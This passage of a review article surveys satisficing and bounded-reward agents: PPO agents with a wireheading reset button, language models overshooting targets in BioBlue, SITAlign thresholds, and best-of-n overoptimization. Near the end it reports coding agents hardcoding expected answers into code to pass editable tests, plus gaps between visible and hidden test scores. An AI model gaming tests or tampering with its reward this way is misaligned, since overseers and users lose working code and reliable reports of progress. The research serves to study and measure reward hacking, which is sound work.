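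The agent has three needs, which are to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount g at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door lowers the corresponding need by 1. A need can't go below 0 or above 1. Written out for one need, the rule is

new need = old need + g − relief, kept between 0 and 1

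The drive and the reward follow Keramati and Gutkin's definition, with a set point of 0:

D = (explore need)² + (grasp need)² + (open need)²

satisfaction reward = D before the step − D after it

If we ignore growth in the need, picking up the key at the start reduces the grasp need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.25. Picking it up again when the need is already 0 gives no reward. Needs can't fall below 0, so this reward has no penalty for excess. The experiment therefore tests a bounded reward but not overshooting.

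At the start, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. No episode can yield more satisfaction than that. Without discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

With discounting, the same sum becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T

Both subtracted terms are at least 0, so the limit still holds.

In half of the main experiments, Metoyer turned "done" into a reset button that sets all three needs to 0. Pressing it at the start gives the agent the full 0.75 at once. This is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. The proof still applies because a press only sets the next D to 0. Pressing again later restores the reward lost as the needs grew since the last press, so it cannot raise the total above 0.75.

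An agent that never completes the task can therefore receive at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. An agent that completes the task can receive considerably more. Suppose it presses the button once and then finishes DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution. The task reward is 1 − 0.9 × 17/640 = 0.98, or about 0.83 after discounting at γ = 0.99. The satisfaction reward brings the total to nearly 1.6.

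To check that this was not a lucky example, Metoyer searched for the shortest solution on 200 layouts of each task and replayed it with the satisfaction reward. With the button available, the best solution he tried returned at least 1.46 on every DoorKey layout and at least 1.56 on every KeyCorridor layout. That solution was to use the button once or twice and then solve the task. The agents therefore had no incentive to give up on the task.

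### What the agents did with the button

Metoyer trained agents with PPO for two million steps per run and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training. PPO estimates how much better each action turned out than expected, and many programs rescale these estimates within each small batch of data, which is called advantage normalization. Half of the DoorKey settings use it.

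| DoorKey setting | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (1/160 per step), normalization on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Slow growth, normalization off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Faster growth (1/40 per step), normalization on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Faster growth, normalization off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs without the button solved the task and none of the 20 with it did.

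The satisfaction reward helped until the agent could trigger it at will. In DoorKey with normalization on, PPO solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 with the slow-growing needs added, and in 1 when the button was also available.

In all four DoorKey settings, the agents with the button typically acted close to randomly rather than learning to press it all the time. With slow growth they pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing among seven actions at random. With faster growth they pressed it on 19% to 27% of steps. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and episodes lasted almost the full 640 steps.

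Their needs nevertheless stayed low. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected a discounted satisfaction reward of 0.69 to 0.72 per episode, more than 90% of the limit.

### Charging for each press

In another set of runs, Metoyer subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each press. The table gives the results for DoorKey with slow growth and normalization on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length at the end of training |
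|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 |

With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button, agents again solved the task in every run, although they learned it more slowly than they did without the button. Seven of the 20 agents still pressed it at least once per episode on average. Metoyer had expected the penalty to make little difference and predicted that agents would solve the task in only three runs.

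He also computed the best policy on a smaller grid, leaving out the need for new views. One press is worth making there if the penalty for it is below about 0.011, and the agent should go on to the goal whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy therefore presses once and solves the task. In 17 of the 20 runs at that penalty, the trained agents kept pressing throughout long episodes and did not learn to solve it, so their failure was not due to the best policy using the button heavily.

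### Why satisfaction does not explain the failure

Someone who knew only the returns could easily mistake these agents for satisficers. Their total return was about 0.7, and a satisficer with a level of 0.7 might also collect that much, ignore the goal and wander. Near-random behaviour would not rule out satisficing, because a satisficer may choose at random among acceptable actions.

But PPO has no aspiration level. It tries to increase expected return, and a return of 1.46 or more was available. Without the button, in the settings where all 20 runs solved the task, agents collected between 0.56 and 0.74 of undiscounted satisfaction reward. The unsuccessful agents with the button collected 0.71 to 0.74. If that much satisfaction had been enough to make PPO stop, it should also have stopped the successful agents that collected about as much.

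The agents with the button failed to learn. Nearly all of them reached the goal, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it again. Most had found it by chance.

Metoyer suggests that the button makes random behaviour too rewarding for learning to get started. A random agent presses it about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so its needs stay low and it probably collects most of the 0.75 without learning anything. The many small rewards for pressing may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. He did not test this explanation. Normalization could contribute to the problem, but switching it off does not show how much, because without it PPO solved DoorKey in none of 20 runs even with the task reward alone.

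A low return or an idle agent is therefore not evidence of satisficing. The same algorithm, with the same needs, solved the task when the shortcut button was missing or carried a penalty of 0.1, so its earlier failure did not reflect an inability to learn the task. A comparison with the best achievable return was also necessary to tell whether abandoning the task was the agent's best option.

### Repeated pick-ups and other misleading signs

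In runs without a button, some agents exploited the satisfaction reward by dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the grasp need. In DoorKey with normalization on, this happened in none of 20 runs with slow growth, 9 of 20 at a growth rate of 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The nine runs at 1/40 are the ones that failed without the button in the first results table.

This habit did not increase reward either. In replays at a growth rate of 1/20, agents kept one need low while the other two rose to nearly 1, and lost between 1.27 and 1.54 of satisfaction reward per episode. In KeyCorridor, some agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but almost all of them stopped. Every KeyCorridor run without the button solved the task.

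Counting repeats proved an unreliable way to detect this behaviour. Metoyer applied the label to any unsuccessful agent with more than five rewarded repeats per episode, but an agent that has learned nothing can exceed five by chance in a long episode. PPO with only the task reward and no normalization had a median of 5.69 pick-ups. He therefore disregarded the label in runs with the button.

### How far the result extends

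The paper is a single-author preprint that tests one learning algorithm on two small tasks. Every run used the same PPO settings, apart from normalization and one run with a different discount factor. These settings include the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly the agent is rewarded for varying its actions. The failed agents acted almost at random, so a lower coefficient might have changed the outcome. The button was also always available, whereas reward channels in real systems may not be.

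The proof of the 0.75 limit holds for any layout and any behaviour, but the claim that solving the task gives a higher return is based on calculations Metoyer made after the experiments, for 200 sampled layouts per task. These calculations assume an agent that sees the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, the shortest solution returned 0.75 or less on 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts, and he needed a longer route with an extra pick-up to exceed the limit on all of them. He never trained agents with the button at that rate.

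A bug also kept the program from registering opened doors during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the environment, and Metoyer could not determine how much this affected training.

He wrote down his predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments, but nobody else can confirm the timing for the last three because he recorded the times himself. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 were not supported. These included his expectations that repeated pick-ups would also occur in the second task, that growing needs would speed up learning, and that agents would keep pressing the button at a cost of 0.1. His predictions that the button would displace the task in DoorKey and KeyCorridor both held.

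## Satisficing tests for language models

Metoyer trained his agents on a bounded reward. An experimenter can instead give a language model a bounded objective in its instructions, without further training, and check whether it stops at the right level. A designer can also leave the model unchanged and put the restraint in the rule that selects among its possible answers.

### Holding a level for 100 steps

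In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike Pihlakas's earlier gridworlds, where an agent had to find food before it could eat the right amount, these tasks have no map. At each step, the model receives the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history of the trial, and replies with one or two whole numbers. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps per task.

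| Task | What the model chooses | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| One need | How much to eat | Keep a level near its target despite random changes |
| Two needs | How much of each of two resources to consume | Keep both levels near their targets |
| Two growing totals | How to divide up to 10 units | Keep the totals balanced, since each extra unit is worth less |
| Renewable resource | How much to harvest | Leave enough to regrow |

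In the task with one need, the model earns 1 point per unit eaten. If the level is more than 10 away from its target, it loses ten times the distance. Random changes lower the level by 1 per step on average, so eating about one unit per step is enough. The model is prompted to "optimise for the best rewards", which come from staying near the target. Total reward would therefore be a fair score here, unlike on most return benchmarks.

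Both models mostly kept a single need near its target. When they had two needs to manage, they often controlled both well for a while and then pushed one far above its target. The table shows three of GPT-4o mini's trials.

| Trial | Start of the marked increase | Consumption of the second resource | Final distance above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Step 67 | 5 units at most steps | 131 |
| 4 | Step 42 | Mostly 3 to 10 units per step | 227 |
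| 6 | Step 8, then steadily from step 31 | 5 units more each time, with a few breaks | 10,978 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how many trials failed in total, but the labels on their examples allow a rough estimate of the minimum. The examples come from annotated files that contain only trials with failures. One example is on the ninth sheet for GPT-4o mini with two needs, so the model probably failed in at least nine of its ten trials, although some of these failures may have been mild, such as needless repetition. By the same reasoning, Claude 3.5 Haiku probably failed in at least six of ten trials with two growing totals.

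Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta's LessWrong post on the study, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, adds that the models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. It also explains that averages hide the problem because failures start at different steps and affect different needs, and successful trials dilute them.

### Were the models maximizing?

The models were not maximizing the reward they received, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimizer. At step 99 of trial 6, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units, which earned it 325 points but lost it about 110,000 for being far above the target. The prompt did not state how to weigh the separate rewards, but no sensible weighting would make that choice worthwhile.

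The same thing happened in the task with two growing totals. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon began putting all 10 units into the first total at every step, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Before any penalty for imbalance, it earned 254 points over the trial, while an even split would have earned about 337. At the last step, it earned less than 1 point and lost 460 for imbalance. Both models did better when they were told in the prompt that balancing the totals was beneficial, but in one of those trials GPT-4o mini still put everything into one total from step 6 onwards.

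With the renewable resource, the two models made opposite mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini harvested too little in one trial. The stock reached its limit of 20, where the model could have taken 5 units at every step without reducing the stock, but it kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer four possible explanations, none of which they tested:

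- The model continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions.
- Under uncertainty, the model falls back on a habit of treating more reward as better.
- Training that adds up several rewards with fixed weights makes it acceptable to pursue one and neglect the rest.
- Long, repetitive tasks shift the model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour.

Trial 6 fits the first explanation best. Consumption rose through 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 to 325, a series that a text predictor would readily continue. The supply was unlimited, so a model trying to maximize consumption could have asked for a million units at once. The tested model also kept the other need within 10 of its target in all the published steps, which does not look like neglect. The cycle of 2, 3 and 4 is also a simple pattern, and in it the model took too little rather than too much.

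Hiding the history would directly test whether a model is copying its past actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the current levels are enough to do the tasks well, so a model that failed only when it could see the history would probably be copying it. Newer models also need testing, since both of these models are well behind current ones.

### Observed and hidden reward in text

The text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* have a hidden flaw, unlike the *BioBlue* tasks. The prompt shows the grid and the available actions but does not describe the goal or the rewards.

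In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove around the track and averaged 24 points of observed reward and 48 of hidden reward. Smaller Qwen models, trained on the observed reward, learned to move back and forth over one tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions reached about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward. The intended behaviour and the exploit therefore differed by about two points of observed reward and nearly 50 points of hidden reward.

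A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In the off-switch environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, close to the maximum, because it did not avoid the cell that could stop it. Its written reasoning shows that it had mistaken the cell for an item to collect. A tester who saw only the score might have concluded that the model accepted interruption.

### Thresholds at the time of answering

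*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses satisficing to choose a language model's answers. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. The rewards come from reward models, networks trained to score answers. The method leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, so a user can set new thresholds without retraining.

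A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each point, SITAlign goes through four steps:

1. It samples several likely next tokens from the language model.
2. It has a baseline model complete the answer after each candidate, and scores the completions to estimate the rewards that the candidate would lead to.
3. It calculates a weight λ for each secondary reward. The weight is 0 if the answer would meet that threshold anyway.
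4. It adjusts the candidates' probabilities and draws one of them.

With a single secondary reward, the adjustment is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^((primary + λ × secondary)/b)

where "primary" and "secondary" are the estimated rewards, and a larger b keeps the choice closer to the original model.

To justify the thresholds, the researchers generated answers to prompts from a safety dataset, grouped the answers by harmlessness score, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or above to be harmless, so the researchers argue that there is no need to push the score higher.

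That result concerns individual answers, but the method applies its threshold to an average. Suppose a model originally assigns equal probabilities to three possible answers. The next table shows the result of applying the formula once to whole answers, with b = 1 and λ chosen so that the average harmlessness is exactly −12.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Probability with no threshold | Probability with an average of −12 |
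|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −20 | 67% | 36% |
| B | 2 | −10 | 24% | 38% |
| C | 1 | −4 | 9% | 26% |

The model meets the threshold on average, but more than a third of the time it gives answer A, which is far below the threshold. Readers found the same ambiguity in Armstrong's satisficer.

SITAlign may also fail to meet its thresholds on average. It estimates the rewards from sampled completions, and it approximates λ because solving for it exactly would take too long for each token. One of the paper's theorems bounds how far a combined score of the primary reward, the margins above the thresholds and the penalty for departing from the original model can fall below its optimum, but that bound alone does not guarantee that each threshold is met.

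### What a win-tie rate measures

The main published measure is a win-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rates an answer at least as good as a competitor's. With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat the leading earlier method, which combines all the rewards into one weighted sum, by 22.3% on this measure for helpfulness. With a threshold on humour, its lead was about 10%.

These figures show which answers GPT-4 preferred. The paper also states that SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold, but a win-tie rate for helpfulness can't support that claim. In the three-answer example, suppose the competitor always gives answer B.

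| System | Win-tie rate for helpfulness | Answers at −12 or above |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 91% | 33% |
| Average of −12 | 74% | 64% |
| Always answer B | 100% (all ties) | 100% |

Removing the threshold raises the win-tie rate from 74% to 91% but nearly halves the share of acceptable answers. The win-tie rate therefore penalizes the restraint the threshold is meant to provide, as a return benchmark does. Counting ties as successes is also a problem because a system that exactly copies its competitor scores 100%.

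Measuring the share of answers that meet each threshold would be a more direct test. This test would still depend on the reward model, so a tester would also need a separate judgement of harm. GPT-4 is a weak choice for that judgement if it also helped to set the threshold, as the researchers suggest, because its mistakes would affect both.

Even if it meets every threshold, SITAlign satisfices only the secondary rewards. It still maximizes the primary reward, helpfulness, within the limits set by the thresholds and the original model, so exploiting a flaw in the helpfulness score would still increase that reward.

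### Choosing the best of n answers

A simpler method is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n complete answers, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the language model's ordinary answers are the base distribution.

To compare this with a quantilizer, give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of ordinary answers that score lower. If there are no ties, the best of n answers ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this shows how much more likely the method makes an answer of rank u:

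n × uⁿ⁻¹

This factor never exceeds n, so best-of-n has the same cap and the same bound on hidden costs as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. But the quantilizer excludes everything below the top 1/n, while best-of-n makes outputs gradually more likely as their rank rises. The next table compares them for n = 10.

| | Best of 10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 10 times | 10 times |
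| Chance of an answer from outside the top tenth | 35% | 0% |
| Average rank | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| χ² divergence from ordinary answers | 4.3 | 9 |

Best-of-10 therefore departs less from ordinary answers on average, but it needs a higher cap than a quantilizer to reach the same average rank. A quantilizer with q = 0.18 matches best-of-10's average rank of 0.91 without making any answer more than 5.5 times as likely.

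The cap loosens as choices are repeated, as it does for a quantilizer. Choosing the best of 10 for each of three replies can make a particular conversation up to 1,000 times as likely as it would be without the selection. Best-of-n also offers little protection if the language model often produces a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly.

### True reward as n grows

In the five-action example, people again take the flawed fifth action 2% of the time and divide the rest evenly among the other four. The table compares the expected returns of best-of-n and a quantilizer with q = 1/n as n increases.

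| n | Best-of-n: proxy | Best-of-n: true | Quantilizer: proxy | Quantilizer: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 9.3 | 2.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 1.1 | 10 | 0 |

The true return of best-of-n peaks at n = 5 or 6. At first, extra samples mostly replace poor actions with good ones. Later they mostly make the flawed action more likely to appear, and by n = 50 the system chooses it 64% of the time. The proxy return rises throughout, so a tester who plotted only the proxy would see no reason to stop increasing n.

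Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels, which let them record both rewards for every answer. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward followed

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures the departure from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β).

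Because d grows slowly with n, a small error in the value of d at the peak becomes a large error in n. A peak at d = 1.5 corresponds to about 25 samples, and one at d = 2 to about 147. A tester should therefore report the whole curve rather than only the best n.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that this rise and fall is a general property of a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n, and propose an algorithm for choosing the best setting. Results can depend on both the number of samples and how strongly the system favours the top score, as in the robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues.

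The system can also use a fixed threshold, sampling until it finds an action with a proxy reward of at least 6, for example. In the example, 51% of ordinary actions qualify, so the system behaves exactly like a 0.51-quantilizer. It takes the flawed action 3.9% of the time and averages a true return of 6.7, about the same as best-of-n at its peak. Allowing more samples does not change these figures, because the system stops at the first acceptable action. But the threshold must be low enough for good actions to reach it. At a threshold of 10, only the flawed action qualifies, and the system would keep sampling until it found that action.

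## What the experiments measure, and what a sufficient test would need

An agent that deliberately holds back is easy to confuse with a maximizer that happened to get a similar return, or with an agent that failed to learn. A penalty for overshooting helps distinguish it from the maximizer, and the last column of the table helps distinguish it from the agent that failed to learn.

| Agent | Who sets the level | Baselines | Measure | Overshooting penalized? | Could the design tell stopping from failing? |
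|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues: quantilizer in a gridworld | Experimenter, as a reward threshold | Two Q-learning agents | Proxy and true reward | No | Yes, because proxy reward was high |
| Carey: quantilizer trained on demonstrations | Experimenter, as a fraction q | Imitator, maximizer | Proxy and true return | No | Yes, except in Pinball, where q had no clear effect |
| Michel and colleagues: SAT-UCB in bandits | Experimenter | UCB1 and three others | Satisficing regret | No | Yes, because a failing agent keeps adding regret |
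| Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, Shinriki and colleagues: RS in bandits | Experimenter, usually just below the best arm | Maximizers, other satisficers | Regret | No | No, because at most one arm was good enough |
| Tsuboya and colleagues: RS² | Experimenter | Two DQNs | Return | No | No, because the agent never had to stop far below the maximum |
| Dumas: aspiration-based DQN | Experimenter, ten targets | Variants of the same agent | Target error | Yes | Partly, by varying the target |
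| Tanaka and colleagues: RADT | Experimenter, seven targets from the data | Other sequence models | Error per episode | Yes | Partly, because plots show when reward stopped but not why |
| Yang and Zhang: Q-ALIGN DT | Experimenter, targets across the range | Other sequence models | Return at a high target, target error | Yes | Mostly, because the same model scored far higher when asked |
| Pihlakas: agents with bounded needs | The environment | Random agent, handwritten rules | Points minus penalties | Yes | No, because the score merges overeating with starving |
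| Metoyer: PPO with a satisfaction reward | The reward function | The same learner without the button | Share of runs solved | No | Yes, because the same learner succeeded without the button |
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose: language models | The prompt | None | Levels and rewards at each step | Yes | Yes, from the levels |
| *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*: SITAlign | User, as a threshold | Weighted sum of rewards | Win-tie rate | No | No, because the rate ignores the threshold |

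In the quantilizer experiments the reward has a hidden flaw, and the experiments with targets penalize overshooting, but no experiment combines the two. So none of them tests whether a modest target keeps an agent from exploiting such a flaw, which is the main reason for building an aspiration-based agent.

Most of the tasks are small, and some of the experiments use ten training runs or fewer. Where the reward has a flaw, the experimenter either added it deliberately or chose a game with a known exploit.

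Results from different rows are not comparable, because which agent looks good depends largely on the measure. In the five-action example with a level of 6, the maximizer has no regret and no satisficing regret, but a target error of 4 and a true return of 0.

### Varying the target

Testing an agent with a single target per task, as Tsuboya and colleagues did, cannot show that the agent follows its target. A tester should spread several targets over the range the learner can reach and check that return rises and falls with them.

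Training a separate agent for each target takes a lot of compute. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests learning policies for many thresholds at once, so that a designer can compare their safety and task performance before choosing one.

Satisficers and quantilizers need a different check from aspiration-based agents. For a satisficer, the tester should vary the satisficing level and record when the agent stops exploring. For a quantilizer, the tester can lower q and check that the proxy return rises.

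### Adding a better-paying option

The next step is to hold the target fixed and give the agent an action with a higher proxy return. Suppose the five-action example has a sixth action, an exploit with a proxy return of 20 and a true return of 0. People take it 1% of the time and each of the other five actions 19.8% of the time.

The 0.4-quantilizer takes the exploit with probability 0.01/0.4 = 0.025 and the fifth action with probability 0.198/0.4 = 0.495. The remaining 0.48 goes to the fourth action. Its expected returns are

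proxy = 0.025 × 20 + 0.495 × 10 + 0.48 × 8 = 9.29

true = 0.48 × 8 = 3.84

The table compares it with other agents. The spread is the standard deviation of the proxy return after the change.

| Agent | Proxy return, before → after | Spread after | True return, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 10 → 20 | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.4-quantilizer | 9 → 9.3 | 2.0 | 4 → 3.84 |
| Imitator of the base distribution | 5.6 → 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 → 3.56 |
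| Target 6, takes the third action | 6 → 6 | 0 | 6 → 6 |
| Target 6, mixes the lowest- and highest-paying actions | 6 → 6 | 9.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Satisficer, level 6, picks evenly among acceptable actions | 8 → 11 | 5.4 | 4.7 → 3.5 |
| Agent that barely learned | 6 → 9.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 → 2.7 |
| Maximizer stuck on the third action | 6 → 6 | 0 | 6 → 6 |

The maximizer's move from 10 to 20 proves that the learner can find the exploit. It doesn't show any new harm, because the maximizer was already using the flaw in the fifth action and getting a true return of 0.

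If the average return of the agent with a target of 6 stays at 6, the agent is not simply maximizing return, but it may still use the exploit. The mixing agent's average also stays at 6, even though it takes the exploit 30% of the time. The standard deviation of its returns reveals the difference, rising from 4.9 to 9.2. Because of that increase, the tester would need nearly 340 episodes instead of about 100 to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.5.

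The last row is a bigger problem, because a maximizer that never learned to look beyond the third action gets the same results as an agent that stopped there on purpose. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the target or show that the same learner can find the exploit.

The quantilizer's small rise in return proves very little, because its size depends on the exploit's proxy reward. If that reward were 1,000, the quantilizer's average proxy return would jump to about 34 with no change in its behaviour or true return. The tester should instead count how often the quantilizer takes the exploit, which should be at most 2.5% of the time. A hundred episodes are too few to distinguish an agent at the limit, which would take the exploit 2.5 times on average, from one at twice the limit, which would take it five times. In 1,000 episodes the expected counts are 25 and 50, which are easy to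 tell apart.

Passing this check would show that the quantilizer limits its use of a rare exploit, but not that it is protected against common ones, since it still takes the flawed fifth action nearly half the time.

The satisficer's rise to 11 is consistent with its rule, because every action it takes is above its level. But the test does expose designs that only reduce the value of extra return. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent will still maximize a utility function that has only been made flatter. For example, if each point above 6 counts for a tenth of a point, the exploit is worth 7.4 and the third action 6, so the agent still takes the exploit.

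The agent must also have had a chance to learn about the new option. A sequence model trained on old recordings would not choose an action missing from its training data, so the tester should put the exploit into 1% of the recordings and retrain. In tasks with many steps, the exploit should appear at different points in the episode. Dima and colleagues note that their planner can start out as a kind of satisficer and later become a proper aspiration-based agent, so its response may depend on when the exploit appears.

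*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in safety evaluation, recommends also reporting whether a behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Here, the tester would remove the sixth action and check whether each agent's return goes back to its earlier value.

### Targets that only an exploit can reach

When the target rises from 6 to 12, the agent can reach it only by using the exploit, because no other action gives more than 10. If the agent mixes the exploit with the fifth action, it takes the exploit 20% of the time, and its target error and true return are both 0. A tester should therefore include at least one target that the agent cannot reach without using an exploit, and decide in advance whether the agent ought to miss it.

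Language models have faced a similar choice in programming tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 problems in a workspace where they could read and edit the tests. In nine problems, the tests rejected some correct solutions or contained cases that violated the instructions. OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers directly into its code in 0.7% of the ordinary problems and in four of these nine. Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 2.1% of the ordinary problems and in three of the nine. Nine problems are a small sample, but the results suggest that an agent's restraint can depend on whether a correct solution is enough to pass.

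### The same learner as a maximizer, and an imitator

To show that a restrained agent could have gone further, the tester should train the same learner to maximize, with the same network, data and training time. Metoyer's runs without the button served this purpose, but Dumas's maximizer in the empty grid was too unreliable to do so.

The test also needs an imitator, to separate the benefit of staying close to human behaviour from the benefit of ranking actions by reward. In the six-action example, the quantilizer's true return is 3.84 higher than the maximizer's but only 0.28 higher than the imitator's, so almost all of its advantage over the maximizer comes from staying close to human behaviour. True returns vary so much between episodes that the tester would need about 1,400 episodes of each agent for the 0.28 difference to reach two standard errors.

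Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that makes better use of such a baseline. They compared models that answer questions about images after reinforcement learning with the same models before it, when they had only learned from examples. Their "newly rewarded failure rate" is the share of answers that a stronger model judges to be reward hacking, among those that earned more proxy reward after reinforcement learning. If this rate is higher than the rate over all answers, the gains in proxy reward are concentrated on failures. A tester could apply the same measure to a quantilizer and its imitator.

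### Scoring with a correct and a flawed proxy

The tester should score the same behaviour twice, once as if the proxy were correct and once with its flaws taken into account. If the fifth and sixth actions really are worth 10 and 20, the maximizer gets a true return of 20, the quantilizer 9.3 and the agent that takes the third action 6. If both actions are worth 0, the true returns are 0, 3.84 and 6.

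The two scores can be used to calculate how likely a flaw must be for restraint to give the higher expected true return. If the proxy is flawed with probability f, the maximizer's expected true return is 20(1 − f), which is below the restrained agent's 6 only when f is above 70%. But if the exploit causes harm worth −100 instead of 0, the maximizer's expected return is 20 − 120f, and a 12% chance of a flaw is enough. The case for restraint therefore depends on how bad the exploit is as well as how likely it is, so experiments in which the worst true return is 0 tend to understate that case.

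A few flaws in the proxy reward can't represent all possible ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward but never reverses its ranking of any two policies in the set. A test of five agents may therefore show no conflict between the proxy and the true reward, even though further training could produce one.

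### The strength of the maximizer

Suppose a weak maximizer has discovered only the first four actions. It takes the fourth and gets a true return of 8, while the restrained agent stops at the third and gets 6. A stronger maximizer finds the exploit and gets 0. The restrained agent behaves the same way in both comparisons, but it looks like a poor design in the first and a good one in the second.

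Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four environments and varied neural network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks lowered the true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other traffic moving but left the car's passengers stuck. More training, finer control and better observations also lowered the true reward in some tasks.

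One exception was the Atari game *River Raid*, where agents rewarded for surviving without shooting played better as their networks grew, because longer flights also earned more points.

Later results are more mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimizing a reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both models' true reward peaked at almost the same distance from their original versions. They warned that this contradicted some of their other internal results.

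Yao and colleagues found less reward hacking in larger models. They used a reward that checked the format of an answer and strongly favoured refusing to answer. As the models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, the share of answers that hacked this reward fell from 42.6% to 18.3%. Even so, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. Under a more extreme reward, given only for one exact refusal phrase, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% between 2 and 8 billion parameters with the DAPO algorithm, but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO.

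*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, though never zero. More searching for solutions did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but a weak model may pass the visible tests honestly and lack the skill for the harder hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues, for example, found honest solutions that failed a hidden test because they missed an edge case. The smaller gap in stronger models may therefore partly reflect greater skill rather than less exploitation.

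The trend over time is unclear as well. Gabor and colleagues saw no significant change in reward hacking across successive models, although it fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder problems than those in their fixed set.

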